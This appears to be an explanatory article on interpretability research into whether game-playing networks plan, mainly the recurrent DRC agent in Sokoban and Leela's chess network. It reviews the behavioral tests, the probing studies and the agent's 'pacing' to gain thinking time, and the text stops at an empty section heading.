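# Behavioral signs of planning in game-playing networks and what their internals later showed

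## What counts as planning in a game-playing network

A neural network that plays a game takes in a position and puts out a move. Some of these networks play well in games that seem to demand foresight, such as chess and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, without being given a program for working out what happens next. Their play alone doesn't show how they choose moves. A network might represent the moves it will make later and use them to pick the present one, or it might have learned many good rules of thumb that apply to the current position.

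A *heuristic* is a rule that picks a move based on features of the current position, without representing any later move. A *plan* is a sequence of future actions that a network represents before it takes them. *Look-ahead* means using represented future moves to choose the current one, even if the network represents only a single line of play. *Search* requires the network to generate several candidate plans, evaluate them and select one.

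*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses the knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, as an example of a heuristic. A network can learn that forks tend to be good from their shape on the board alone, without representing the capture that follows. A player who looks ahead to the capture chooses the same move, so an observer can't tell from the move which method produced it. A network can also use heuristics in some positions and look-ahead in others. Jenner and colleagues expected look-ahead only in complicated positions and claimed it only for some of those.

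### Sokoban and the Boxoban levels

Sokoban is a Japanese puzzle video game from the early 1980s. The player walks around a walled warehouse, one square at a time, and wins by getting every box onto a marked target. Any box may go on any target. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player cannot pull boxes or push two at once, so some pushes cannot be undone.

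Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2018), in *boxoban levels*, draw levels in text, with `#` for a wall, `@` for the player, `$` for a box and `.` for a target. Here is a small trap in that notation:

```
########
# $  . #
# .  $ #
#    @ #
########
```

The player stands directly below a box, which is directly below a target. Stepping up is a tempting first move because it pushes the box onto the target, but it makes the level unwinnable. Both boxes are then in the top row, which has only one target, and neither can be pushed back down because the player would have to stand inside the wall. The winning solution takes thirteen moves. The player walks around the lower box by moving right and then up, and takes three steps left to push it onto the lower target. The player then circles to the top left corner and pushes the other box three squares right onto the upper target.

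The Sokoban program JSoko, whose help pages catalog such traps, calls this kind a bipartite deadlock. Each box could still reach a target, but the boxes cannot all be on targets at the same time. Simpler deadlocks need only one box, such as a box in a corner that has no target.

Culberson proved in *Sokoban is PSPACE-complete* (1997) that Sokoban is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and no limit on time. His proof turns a computation with limited memory into a level that has a solution exactly when the computation halts and accepts its input. A quick rule that solves every level is therefore very unlikely to exist. But the proof concerns levels of any size and has little bearing on small boards with a few boxes, where good heuristics might work well.

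The experiments mostly use small boards. Boxoban, the public collection that Guez and colleagues released, has computer-generated levels on a 10 by 10 grid, each with four boxes and four targets. The outermost squares are always walls, which leaves an 8 by 8 area to play in. The *unfiltered* set contains levels as the program generated them, with 900,000 for training.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) built the two harder sets from levels that trained neural networks failed to solve. They trained a small network, wiped its memory at every move, and found that it still solved about 95% of the easy levels. Newly generated levels that it could not solve in ten attempts became the *medium* set, with 450,000 levels for training and 50,000 for testing. They then tested a larger network, which solved around 85% of a mixture of easy and medium levels,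 on a separate batch of medium levels. The first 3,332 that it failed to solve in ten attempts became the *hard* set. So "hard" means hard for an earlier network of the same family, and the medium set probably favors agents that can carry information from one move to the next.

### The DRC network

That family is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, which Guez and colleagues introduced in the same 2019 paper. It is a *model-free agent*, meaning it learns from reward alone, with no built-in model of the game's rules and no planning program. In Sokoban, the agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again, earns 10 for finishing the level, and loses 0.01 for every step. In the trap above, the agent earns a point immediately. An episode ends after at most 120 steps.

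At each move, an encoder made of a few convolutional layers first turns the picture of the level into a grid with 32 numbers for every square. A convolutional layer slides one small window of weights across the whole board, so it applies the same rule at every square.

The encoded picture then goes into a stack of ConvLSTM layers. An LSTM is a recurrent network, one whose state at one step feeds into the next, and it has learned gates that control what its memory loses, takes in and passes on. If $c$ is the old memory and $\tilde{c}$ the candidate for new content, a layer computes

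$$c' = f \odot c + i \odot \tilde{c}, \qquad h = o \odot \tanh(c'),$$

where $f$, $i$ and $o$ are the forget, input and output gates and $\odot$ multiplies number by number. In a ConvLSTM this memory keeps the shape of the board. Every square has its own place in it, with 32 numbers, one for each *channel*. That turned out to be a gift to later researchers, who could look for information about a square at the place that corresponds to the square.

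The network runs through the stack several times before it moves. One run is a *tick*. A DRC(D,N) has D layers and makes N ticks for each move in the game, so the most studied version, DRC(3,3), passes through nine layers in sequence. Writing $s$ for the memory and output of all layers together, $x_t$ for the encoded picture and $g$ for one tick, its computation at time $t$ is

$$s_t = g(g(g(s_{t-1}, x_t), x_t), x_t).$$

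The network uses the same weights at every tick, and the last layer's output also feeds into the first layer at the next tick. A 3 by 3 window reaches only neighboring squares, so each layer also receives a summary of the whole board from the previous tick, made from the average and maximum of each channel.

The term $s_{t-1}$ matters most for planning. The memory does not reset between moves, so whatever the network computed before its last move is still available for the next one. A network without recurrence has to start over at every position.

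Finally, an output head converts the last layer's output after the last tick into a probability for each move and an estimate of the reward still to come. In training, moves that lead to more reward than the estimate become more likely. The network is small by current standards. The DRC(3,3) trained in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) has 1.29 million weights.

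### Chess networks with and without search

In chess, by contrast, the best-known networks are paired with a search program. AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess, Go and shogi, and Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine on the same pattern, both combine a network with Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores a tree of possible continuations. The network has a policy output, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value output, which predicts the result of the game. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how these parts interact in Leela. The policy output steers the search toward promising moves, and the value output scores each position the search reaches. Moves with a higher probability or a better predicted result receive more visits, and the engine plays the most-visited move. Training uses games the engine plays against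 itself. It adjusts the policy output to match the share of visits each move received, and the value output to predict how the game ended.

Researchers can also run the network without the search. It then serves as a *policy network*, which takes a position as input, assigns each move a probability in one pass through its layers, and plays the most probable move. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) attribute superhuman play to the network and the search together, but they studied what the network alone had learned. Jenner and colleagues likewise removed the search from Leela to look for algorithms inside the network. Leela's network is a 15-layer transformer, and without the search, any look-ahead has to happen in a single pass through those layers.

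### Three definitions of planning

Researchers who asked whether such networks plan did not all mean the same thing. Guez and colleagues took what they called a behaviorist approach. Many definitions require an agent to deliberate explicitly with a model of its environment, which makes planning a matter of mechanism. Against this they offered a thought experiment. Suppose that someone trains a deep network on examples until it imitates a planner almost perfectly. Should a definition of planning exclude it? (Leela's policy network, which learns to match the output of a search, comes fairly close to the case.)

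"An Investigation of Model-Free Planning" proposes judging whether an agent plans by its behavior. An agent that plans should handle layouts it has never seen, because it can compute an answer during play. It should need relatively little training data, because the rules of a game should be easier to learn than the value of every position. It should also perform better when it has more time to compute before acting. The DRC network met all three criteria in the paper's tests.

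An agent could meet all these criteria without having a plan. For example, a recurrent network could learn a long list of warning patterns and check a few more of them against the board at each tick, without its activations ever containing a later move. On the small level above, the network would find a box one push away from a target on the first tick and favor that push. On the second tick, it would find that the top row already holds as many boxes as targets, and block the push. Extra time would therefore help the agent avoid the trap. Because the patterns are local and fit any layout, the agent could also generalize and learn from few levels.

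Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, raised this worry about the DRC itself: its behavior might come from complex learned heuristics. They therefore set conditions on what happens inside. An agent plans, on their account, if it

1. forms plans, meaning sequences of potential future actions,
2. evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and
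3. is influenced by them when it acts.

The imagined pattern-checker meets none of these criteria. Bush and colleagues meant planning at the moment of decision, not the use of a model during training, and their definition stayed close to older usage. Classical AI treats planning as searching for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Work on reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, usually adds that the agent must consult an explicit model of its world. Bush and colleagues dropped that requirement because it would exclude model-free agents by definition, but they still required the agent to predict consequences by some method.

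An agent that checks for known traps may make the same moves as one that traces out consequences. For someone who only wants a strong player, the difference probably doesn't matter, and the behaviorist definition is good enough. It does matter for predicting what the agent will do in unfamiliar positions. The pattern-checker fails at the first trap missing from its list, while the agent that traces out consequences has some chance of noticing a new kind of trap. An observer can also read a represented plan before the agent acts on it.

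Taufeeque and colleagues instead distinguished having a plan from searching for one, complaining that the 2019 claim of internal planning had never been made precise. They defined a plan as the sequence of actions after the present moment. A network *causally represents* a plan if a simple model $m$ can extract it from the network's current state $z_t$, and if changing $z_t$ changes the agent's actions in the way $m$ predicts. To extract the plan, $m$ must give roughly the action that the agent takes at a future position $s_k$, so that $a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k)$. Search further requires the network to evaluate several complete or partial plans and choose the best.

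The two internal definitions differ on whether planning requires evaluation. A network that lays out one route for each box and follows it without evaluating alternatives has a causally represented plan in the sense of Taufeeque and colleagues, but it does no search and fails the second condition of Bush and colleagues. This difference matters in practice because both groups examined DRC(3,3) networks. Bush and colleagues described an algorithm that resembles search, while Taufeeque and colleagues reported, with low confidence, no explicit search. Chess raises the similar question of whether a network follows one line of play or considers several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that Leela considers several.

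### Reading and changing activations

An outside observer can test the behaviorist definition, but testing the other two requires access to the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute for a given input.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a fact from a network's activations, for instance whether a box will move left off a certain square. For each possible answer $k$, the probe multiplies the activations $g$ by a list of weights $w_k$ and adds up the products to get a score, $\ell_k = w_k \cdot g$. It returns the answer with the highest score. Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful classifier could work out the fact by itself even if the network had not. Bush and colleagues used probes with as few as 160 weights. They also trained matching probes on the raw board, to see how much of a probe's success came from the network's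 own computation.

A successful probe shows that a network encodes some information, but not that the network uses it. The DRC feeds the encoded picture into every layer, so a probe may be able to read anything that follows easily from the picture at any layer, whether or not the network uses it. A probe can also predict future moves when there is no plan, because the later moves of an agent with fixed habits are partly predictable from the present position. McGrath and colleagues said that their own probes in AlphaZero measure correlation, not causation. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict which box their agent would push next, and it reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 74 out of 100. But when they edited the activations to change the probe's answer, the agent's action changed to match in only about 5% of cases.

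This kind of editing is a *causal intervention*, in which a researcher changes activations or weights and checks whether behavior changes as predicted. The simplest version adds a probe's weights to the activations, $g' = g + w_k$, to push the network toward representing answer $k$. Success is strong evidence that the network uses the representation, but failure is harder to interpret because the edit itself may have been flawed. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected this in some of their own cases, where they had changed the activations at one square while the rest of the board still carried contradictory information.

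*Activation patching* replaces some of a network's activations with values from another run of the same network. The researcher runs the network on a position and on a slightly altered copy, say with one pawn removed, then repeats the first run with the activations at one place swapped for those from the second. If the preferred move changes, that place held information that the choice depended on. A crude alteration disturbs almost everything in the network, so Jenner and colleagues looked for small alterations that changed the best move in ways a weaker network mostly missed.

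*Ablation* means removing something from a network, usually by setting it to zero, and measuring the damage. Removing any large part of a network is likely to hurt performance, so the result means little without a comparison. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) erased what 37 channels of a DRC had carried over from earlier ticks. The share of solved levels fell by 41% when they chose the channels at random from those they had labeled as carrying the plan, and by about 10% when they used the 37 channels with other labels.

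These tools suit the first and third conditions of Bush and colleagues fairly well, since researchers can use probes to look for plans and interventions to test whether the plans influence action. A plan can influence the choice of action without determining it. Sandmann and colleagues found chess puzzles in which Leela's network represented the moves of the winning line, and those representations raised the probability of the right move, but the network still gave a different move a higher probability. Evaluation, the second condition, is the hardest to test. Bush and colleagues looked for it in decoded plans that the agent abandoned for better ones. Taufeeque and colleagues tried in 2024 to find a stored value for each plan and could not.

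## Extra thinking time and other performance tests in Sokoban

The DRC passed Guez and colleagues' three behavioral tests for planning, but passing is evidence of planning only to the extent that an agent that had good heuristics but didn't plan would have failed.

### Success on unseen levels

Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) and six other networks on unfiltered Boxoban levels, then tested them on unfiltered levels held out from training. Three of the six had planning built into their structure. I2A learns a model of the game and uses it to simulate future moves before acting. ATreeC builds a small tree of possible futures. VIN, the value iteration network, repeats a calculation that spreads estimates of future reward across a map. The other three were generic. The CNN and the ResNet are stacks of convolutional layers with no memory between moves, and the flat LSTM has a memory that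 isn't arranged like the board.

| Network | Built-in planning structure | Test levels solved after 20 million training steps | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | no | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | no | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | no | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | yes | 21% | 84% |
| Flat LSTM(3,3) | no | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | yes | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | yes | 12% | 56% |

Testing on unseen levels rules out memorized answers but little else, because the test levels come from the same generator as the training levels, and rules of thumb that work on one set should work on the other. The plain CNN beat all three networks with built-in planning. Its score doesn't show whether it had learned to plan within a single pass or whether an agent can solve 92% of these levels without planning.

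The competitors' scores also depend on how well their structure and training suit the task. I2A's originally reported score was 90%. Guez and colleagues attribute their lower figure to a fixed set of training levels, which allowed overfitting, and to training I2A's model of the game alongside the agent instead of beforehand. VIN did much better at finding a path around obstacles on a 32 by 32 grid, the kind of problem it was designed for. It solved 97% of these levels, against 99% for the DRC, and learned faster than the DRC at first.

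The DRC's memory helps it. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compares ConvLSTM agents that differ only in whether they have a connection carrying the final activations from one move into the first layer at the next. Agents with the connection earned more reward in Sokoban at every setting tested. They did best with two to four layers, while agents without it kept improving with more layers. Information from earlier moves can apparently replace some computation the agent would otherwise repeat. That information could be a plan, but it could also be a record of pushes the agent has already found to be traps.

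In *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) trained a new DRC(3,3), which has memory, and a new ResNet, which does not. The DRC solved 99.3% of unfiltered levels and the ResNet 97.9%. On the hard set, the DRC solved 42.8% and the ResNet 26.2%. They then compared versions of the two networks saved at different points in training. Versions that were equally good on unfiltered levels were also about equally good on medium and hard ones. This is surprising, since the medium set consists of levels that a network without memory had failed to solve. The DRC's wider lead on the hard set is therefore about what its higher score on unfiltered levels would predict, and isn't evidence that memory matters most on hard levels.

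### Few training levels, more boxes and harder puzzles

To test how well networks learn from little data, Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) and the smaller DRC(1,1) on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 levels, repeating the same levels throughout training. They measured the *generalization gap*, which is the share of training levels a network solves minus the share of new levels it solves. With 10,000 training levels, the gap was 6.5% for DRC(3,3) and 33.5% for DRC(1,1).

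DRC(3,3)'s better performance on new levels may be surprising, because bigger networks usually have more room to memorize. To check whether the result came from the way reinforcement learning explores, Guez and colleagues trained the same two networks to imitate an expert player, which removes exploration. The two made about the same number of errors on small training sets, but DRC(3,3) again did better on new levels.

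This is good evidence against memorization but weaker evidence for planning, because the pattern-checker imagined earlier would also generalize from few levels. Both networks in the comparison are also DRCs. DRC(1,1) has fewer weights and does about a third of the computation, but it too plays better with extra time. The comparison therefore shows that more layers and ticks help a DRC generalize, but not what the network uses them for.

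In another test, networks trained on levels with four boxes had to solve levels with up to seven on a grid of the same size. With seven boxes, DRC(3,3) lost 3.5% of its performance and still solved more than 90% of levels, while DRC(1,1) lost 18.5%. This test is harder for heuristics, because a crowded board produces jams that seldom occur with four boxes and that the heuristics may not cover. But I2A, which simulates future moves, had lost 34% in its creators' version of the same test, so a small loss is evidently not a reliable sign of look-ahead.

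How well the DRC solves harder puzzles depends on the levels it practiced on. After a billion training steps, the DRC(3,3) that Guez and colleagues trained on medium levels solved 91.5% of medium test levels, while the one that Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained on unfiltered levels solved 70.4% of medium levels. The two implementations differ in details, but most of the gap probably comes from the training levels. An agent that simply worked out the consequences of its moves should depend less on practice, though a planner also has to learn which sequences of moves are worth exploring.

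Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also tested their network on puzzles by human designers, many of them larger than the 10 by 10 training grid. It solved 87% of a collection made for children, 31% of the Microban collection, and none of the 50 levels in a collection called "Sokoban". They then built levels in which the agent must push boxes through zigzag lanes. The network solved these up to 15 by 15, with five lanes. On larger levels, it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but never found the rest of the route.

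### Extra steps before the first move

In the most informative of the 2019 tests, Guez and colleagues forced trained networks to do nothing for up to ten time steps at the start of each level, without changing the networks or the levels. During each of these *thinking steps*, the agent sees the same position again while its memory keeps updating. With $k$ thinking steps, a DRC(3,3) makes $3(k+1)$ ticks before its first move, so ten steps give it 33 ticks.

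Five networks trained on unfiltered levels each played the same 5,000 medium-difficulty levels. The DRC networks solved about 5% more levels when given extra thinking steps. A fully connected LSTM with one layer and one tick per move did not improve.

Extra thinking time should help a planner that hasn't finished its plan, but not an agent whose heuristics need only one look at the board, because the board hasn't changed. Unlike the other tests, this one separates planning from the simplest kind of heuristic play. It doesn't rule out the pattern-checker, which applies its heuristics gradually. The comparison with the flat LSTM doesn't help much either, because that network played Sokoban poorly and might have lacked either good gradual heuristics or a planning algorithm.

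Guez and colleagues concluded from the three tests together that a model-free agent "can learn to exhibit many of the behavioural characteristics of planning". Their discussion went a little further, saying that the results suggest the networks learn an approximate planning algorithm suited to the game, and that the agent appears to compute its plan over many steps. They did not look for that plan inside the network or say what the algorithm was. They also left open whether the approach would work in environments as complex as the real world.

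### Which levels the extra time rescues

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues repeated the thinking-time test on 50,000 medium levels. Their DRC(3,3) solved 76.6% without extra time and 81.3% with six thinking steps, a gain of 4.7 percentage points. They put the 2019 paper's gain at 4.5 points. More than six steps brought no further improvement, and Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Pacing Outside the Box*, describe the curve from there as flat or slightly falling. Bush and colleagues found a gain on both medium and hard levels in a DRC(3,3) they had trained separately, so the effect isn't limited to one training run.

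Thinking time helped overall, but it made the agent worse on some levels. Six thinking steps turned failure into success on 6.9% of all levels and success into failure on 2.2%. The agent also found a faster solution to 19% of levels and a slower one to 5%. In one level that it solved more slowly, it began with a different box after thinking and then had to walk back for the others. The DRC is therefore less reliable than a planner that keeps its best plan so far and replaces it only with a better one, since such a planner would rarely do worse with more time.

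To find out which levels need more time, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues computed the shortest solutions with A*, a standard search algorithm. Levels that the agent first solved after more thinking steps tended to have longer shortest solutions. The number of positions A* had to examine was only weakly related to the thinking steps needed. They suspected that this number depends more on A*'s rule for choosing where to look than on the level. Alternatively, the DRC may use its extra time more for following long routes than for comparing many alternatives. The correlation with length fits a planner that builds its plan piece by piece, but an agent that slowly checks for traps could also produce it, because long solutions offer more chances to fall into one.

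Garriga-Alonso and colleagues recorded when each box reached a target. Averaged over all levels, thinking steps made the agent place every box sooner. On levels it solved only with six thinking steps, the agent placed the first three boxes later than it had without them, and the fourth sooner. Without the extra time, it seems to have taken easy points and made the level unwinnable. In one example, the agent without thinking steps pushes one box a square to the right before going to fetch a second, and by then a third box can no longer reach its target. With thinking steps, it fetches the second box first and solves the level.

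The delay for the first three boxes is more convincing than the gain for the fourth. Without thinking steps, the agent failed all these levels, so it never had four boxes on targets at once. It could have placed a fourth box only after pushing another off its target, which makes the comparison for that box odd.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that training can produce an agent that moves too soon because acting quickly can increase its average reward. Their agent loses 0.1 points for each step, ten times the penalty in the 2019 paper. Training also discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.97 per step, so the 10 points for finishing a level 30 steps from now are worth only $10 \times 0.97^{30} \approx 4$. An agent that solves most levels quickly and ruins a few can therefore score higher on average than one that always deliberates.

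A planner and the pattern-checker would both make these early pushes when they had too little time and avoid them when given more. The box timings therefore show that extra time helps the agent give up an immediate reward for a larger one later, but not that it has represented the moves that lead to the larger one.

### Whether the memory is only settling

The gain might also come from filling the DRC's memory with information about the board. The memory contains none at the start of a level, but most training takes place later in the episode, when the memory already contains the layout. Repeating the first picture a few times might bring the memory into the range of states that the weights work well for. Play would then improve even if the network never represented a future move.

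The leveling-off after six steps fits this explanation. The flat LSTM is slight evidence against it, because its memory also starts out empty, yet it gained nothing from extra thinking time. The link with solution length is a bigger difficulty, since settling alone doesn't explain why levels with long solutions should need more time.

Bush and colleagues tested the role of distance directly, with handmade levels built around a corridor. A simplified level of this type looks like this:

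```
##########
#   ######
#   ######
# @$.  $.#
#   ######
##########
```

Stepping right pushes the near box onto a target and earns a point, but it also blocks the corridor, so the player can never reach the box at the far end. The player must first go below the near box, push it up out of the way, and finish the work in the corridor before bringing the near box back to its target.

Bush and colleagues made 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths. With a corridor of two squares, their agent solved at least half the levels without any thinking steps. It needed one thinking step to do so with six squares, two with ten, and three with fourteen. The tempting push looks the same at every corridor length, and only the distance to the neglected box changes.

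This result rules out a fixed warm-up period and is hard to reconcile with a checker that looks only at the area around the push, because information has to travel along the corridor. The size of the network's windows doesn't fully explain the delay either. A signal can cross one square per layer, or nine squares per time step in a DRC(3,3), but the agent needs about one more step for every four extra squares.

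A skeptic can still call this settling rather than planning, but many planning methods also work by settling. Value iteration, which VIN imitates, updates the value of every square from its neighbors until the values stop changing. A network could also settle without representing which moves the agent will make. It might spread a simple warning, such as "there is a box down here that needs work", from square to square until it reaches the entrance, and its memory would take longer to settle in a longer corridor. Once the settling time depends on the route, the disagreement is about what the settled state contains, and counting solved levels can't resolve it.

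### When the gain appears in training

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also tracked the thinking-time gain through two billion steps of training. They measured it as the share of levels the agent solved with eight thinking steps minus the share it solved without extra time. A strong gain had appeared by 70 million steps, less than 4% of the way through. After 100 million steps, the agent solved 95% of unfiltered levels but only 48% of medium ones, so the gain appeared at about the time it had mastered the easy levels. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent after every million steps and found that the gain emerged within the first 50 million.

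From then on, the gain kept growing on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest two reasons for the decline. As the agent's heuristics improve, fewer medium levels require much computation. The agent may also learn to make time by pacing, so the forced steps would add less. A third reason may be that the agent had fewer failures left to fix, since the share of medium levels it failed without extra time fell from 52% at 100 million steps to 23% at the end.

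An agent that relies on quick heuristics, and keeps learning more of them, should need extra thinking time less and less, at least on the kinds of level it meets in training. An agent that uses a slow general procedure should keep benefiting from extra time on levels that are hard enough. The medium curve looks like the first case and the hard curve like the second. One network could well do both, using quick rules where they are enough and a slower computation elsewhere.

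## Pacing: how Sokoban agents make their own thinking time

Thinking steps are a delay that experimenters impose, but Garriga-Alonso and colleagues noticed in 2024 that their DRC(3,3) also delays on its own. Early in a level, it often walks a few squares and comes back to where it was before it starts pushing boxes. They called this *pacing* and measured it by looking for *cycles*, sequences of steps that return the agent and every box to where they were when the sequence began.

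In a blog post for FAR AI, the research organization that trained the agent, Taufeeque and colleagues describe a level where the agent paces at the start as if it were "buying time". With thinking steps, it takes a more direct path and finishes sooner. In an example of this pacing from their full paper, the agent walks to one square, up to a target, down to a second square, back up to the first and down to the second again before it starts pushing boxes. With six thinking steps, it goes straight to the first box it needs.

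Walking in a loop can replace thinking steps because the DRC's memory keeps updating while the agent moves. A loop of four steps leaves the board unchanged but gives the network 12 more ticks. The main difference from four thinking steps is that the picture changes a little as the agent walks. A ResNet, which has no memory, would gain nothing from the loop.

The agent sees the whole level at every step, so it can't be pacing to scout. A four-step loop incurs 0.4 points in penalties. If the agent is 30 steps from finishing the level, the delay also takes about 0.5 points off the discounted reward for finishing. Training should remove such loops unless they gain the agent more reward than they lose.

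### The order of publication

The first version of the pacing paper, from July 2024, treated the network as a black box. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues reported what the agent did with and without extra time and suggested that it paces to get time to think. They presented the paper at a workshop at ICML, a machine learning conference. The workshop was on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. In that month's blog post, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote that the details of the internal planning process "remain mysterious" and invited other researchers to look for them.

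Later versions added probes and interventions. The third version appeared on May 30, 2025, a few weeks after Bush and colleagues published their probe results. Taufeeque and colleagues call the two projects concurrent and credit Bush's team with the idea of probing one square at a time. The two papers share an author, Garriga-Alonso.

The explanation of pacing appeared in print before either team published a plan decoded from its agent, so it was a real prediction about the network's internals. It was not a very surprising one, because the 2019 thinking-time results had already led researchers to suspect that the network was planning.

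### Replacing the walk with thinking steps

An agent that steps back and forth between two squares passes through many overlapping cycles. After merging these, Taufeeque and colleagues counted 13,702 cycles on the medium validation levels. Most began within the first five steps. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a later set of slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, gives a median starting step of 4 and a mean of 8.3, so some cycles begin much later.

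If the agent paces to get more ticks, giving it extra ticks before it moves should make pacing unnecessary. Six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the cycles in the first five steps. This fits the explanation, but the extra thinking steps could also change the agent's whole approach to a level and remove the cycles as a side effect.

A more precise test replaced each cycle with a pause of the same length. If the agent had walked a loop of N steps, the researchers returned it to the start of the loop, held it there for N thinking steps, and then let it move again. In their blog post, Taufeeque and colleagues report that 82% of the cycles disappeared. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then went through exactly the same positions for at least 30 steps as it had after walking the loop. In these levels, the agent seems to have needed the thinking steps, and the walk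 itself seems to have made little difference.

It's hard to say how impressive 60% is. Exact agreement is a strict standard, because an agent can often reach a box by two routes of equal length, and switching between them would count as a failure. But a cramped board may allow only one sensible route, which the agent would follow with or without the pause. Pausing the agent at random moments when it wasn't about to pace would give a useful baseline.

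### Retraining with a cheaper way to wait

The agent can only move up, down, left or right, so it has no action for standing still. Taufeeque and colleagues trained new agents with such an action, called a *no-op*. The penalty for a move was still 0.1 points, while the penalty for a no-op ranged from 0.05 to 0.1 points across the training runs. A no-op counts as a step in a cycle, because it leaves the agent and the boxes where they were.

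When no-ops carried a smaller penalty, the agents used more of them in place of walking in loops, and the total number of steps they spent in cycles stayed about the same.

This is the best behavioral evidence that the agent learned to delay because delaying was useful. An agent that loops to gain time should switch to whatever gains time with the smallest penalty. If the loops were navigation errors, a low-penalty no-op wouldn't correct them, so the agents would have kept looping and any no-ops would have raised the total.

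Halving the penalty for a no-op didn't make the agents wait longer overall, probably because the penalty is smaller than the loss from delaying the reward for finishing. When that reward is 30 steps away, one step of delay reduces its present value by about 0.12 points, while halving the penalty recovers only 0.05.

A weakness of the experiment is that it compares separately trained networks of unequal skill, which solved from about 60% to 70% of levels. Less skilled agents may make more accidental loops, which could hide a change in the number of useful ones.

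A learned delay doesn't imply that the agent keeps track of its need for time. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to read from the network's activations whether the agent was in a cycle. It reached an F1 score of 31 out of 100, against 13 for a probe that always predicts a cycle. They concluded that the network probably doesn't represent whether it is pacing. Their later slides describe the agent as "waiting for the eureka moment when it thinks it can solve the level", which goes well beyond what the tests support. The same behavior could come from two simpler habits, pushing a box only when one push is clearly better than the alternatives and taking harmless steps until then.

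### Accidents, indecision and lost levels

Some cycles are probably accidents, since about a quarter of the early ones remain after six thinking steps. The smaller DRC(1,1) also paces, and extra thinking steps remove only about 60% of its cycles. Taufeeque and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign that the weaker network makes more accidental loops. But DRC(1,1) runs only one tick per step, so each thinking step gives it a third as many ticks as DRC(3,3) gets. Some of its remaining loops could occur because it still hasn't had enough time to think.

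Indecision is harder to separate from a need for time. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with a single box next to a target and two equally good paths for the agent. The sketch below has the same structure:

```
#######
#     #
# #$# #
# #.# #
# ### #
#  @  #
#######
```

The player has to reach the square above the box and push down. The paths around the left and right each take eight steps, plus one for the push. In the researchers' level, the agent took three steps to the right, went back to the start, and then took the left path. It wasted six steps, or 0.6 points, on a choice between equally good paths. The level is easy, so difficulty doesn't explain the loop.

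Neither the replacement test nor the no-op experiment can rule out this kind of loop. In the replacement test, if the network's memory settles on one of the paths during a pause, the agent will set off in one direction and the cycle will disappear, just as it would if the agent had needed the time to find a path at all. In the no-op experiment, training could teach an undecided agent to stand still until the tie breaks. Exact ties are presumably less common in ordinary levels than in a level built to contain one, but near ties may not be.

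It's debatable whether indecision is a rival explanation or a version of the same one. In both cases, the agent starts walking before it has settled on a route, and more ticks let it settle. But when the loop begins, an undecided agent has found two adequate routes and hasn't chosen between them, while an agent that needs time to plan hasn't yet found an adequate route.

Once an agent has made a level unwinnable, it may circle until the episode ends, and those cycles have nothing to do with preparing a solution. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore excluded cycles that came after that point. Lost levels would be unlikely to explain most cycles anyway, because most occur in the first few steps, when an agent has seldom had time to ruin the level.

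The agent can also get stuck in a level it could still solve. In one training level, it pushes a box onto a target, removes it, pushes another box onto the same target, and repeats this indefinitely. Taufeeque and colleagues compare this to Sussman's anomaly, described by Gerald Sussman in 1973, in which a program that works on its goals one at a time keeps undoing one goal to achieve another. Such cases are rare, and this one isn't pacing because the agent is moving boxes. But it shows that more ticks aren't always enough, since the network gets 360 of them in a 120-step episode and still doesn't solve the level.

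### Why the agent doesn't pace more

On 6.9% of medium levels, the agent fails on its own but succeeds with six forced thinking steps. It therefore paces too little or not at all on those levels, since forced steps would not help an agent that always made the time it needed.

The scoring explains this fairly well. Forced steps don't lower the agent's score, but every step of a loop does. The agent trained on mostly easy levels, where a habit of long delays would have lost points. To pace only when doing so raises its score, the agent would need some early sign that a level is hard.

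Training could also teach only so much pacing, because episodes ended after 91 to 120 steps. When Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the network to larger boards, it solved one level from the human-designed XSokoban collection with 128 thinking steps but not with 64 or fewer. An agent that paced for 128 steps in training would have run out of time before pushing a box.

In the blog post, Taufeeque and colleagues say the agent paces on harder levels. The cycle counts support a narrower claim about when in a level the agent paces and what can replace pacing. A direct test would take levels of the same size and compare how often the agent paces on those it can solve without extra time and those it can't.

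Pacing strengthens the thinking-time result in two ways. First, it developed during training despite the penalty, so extra ticks must have been useful to the agent in ordinary play. The gain from forced steps alone might have been a side effect of an artificial test, since the agent never met such steps in training. Second, pacing makes it less likely that memory warm-up is the whole explanation, because half of the cycles begin at step 4 or later, when the network has already made at least 12 ticks on the level.

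None of this shows what the network computes while the agent paces. The pattern-checker described earlier could also learn to pace, because each loop would let it check more patterns before it pushed a box.

### What pacing predicts about the network's activations

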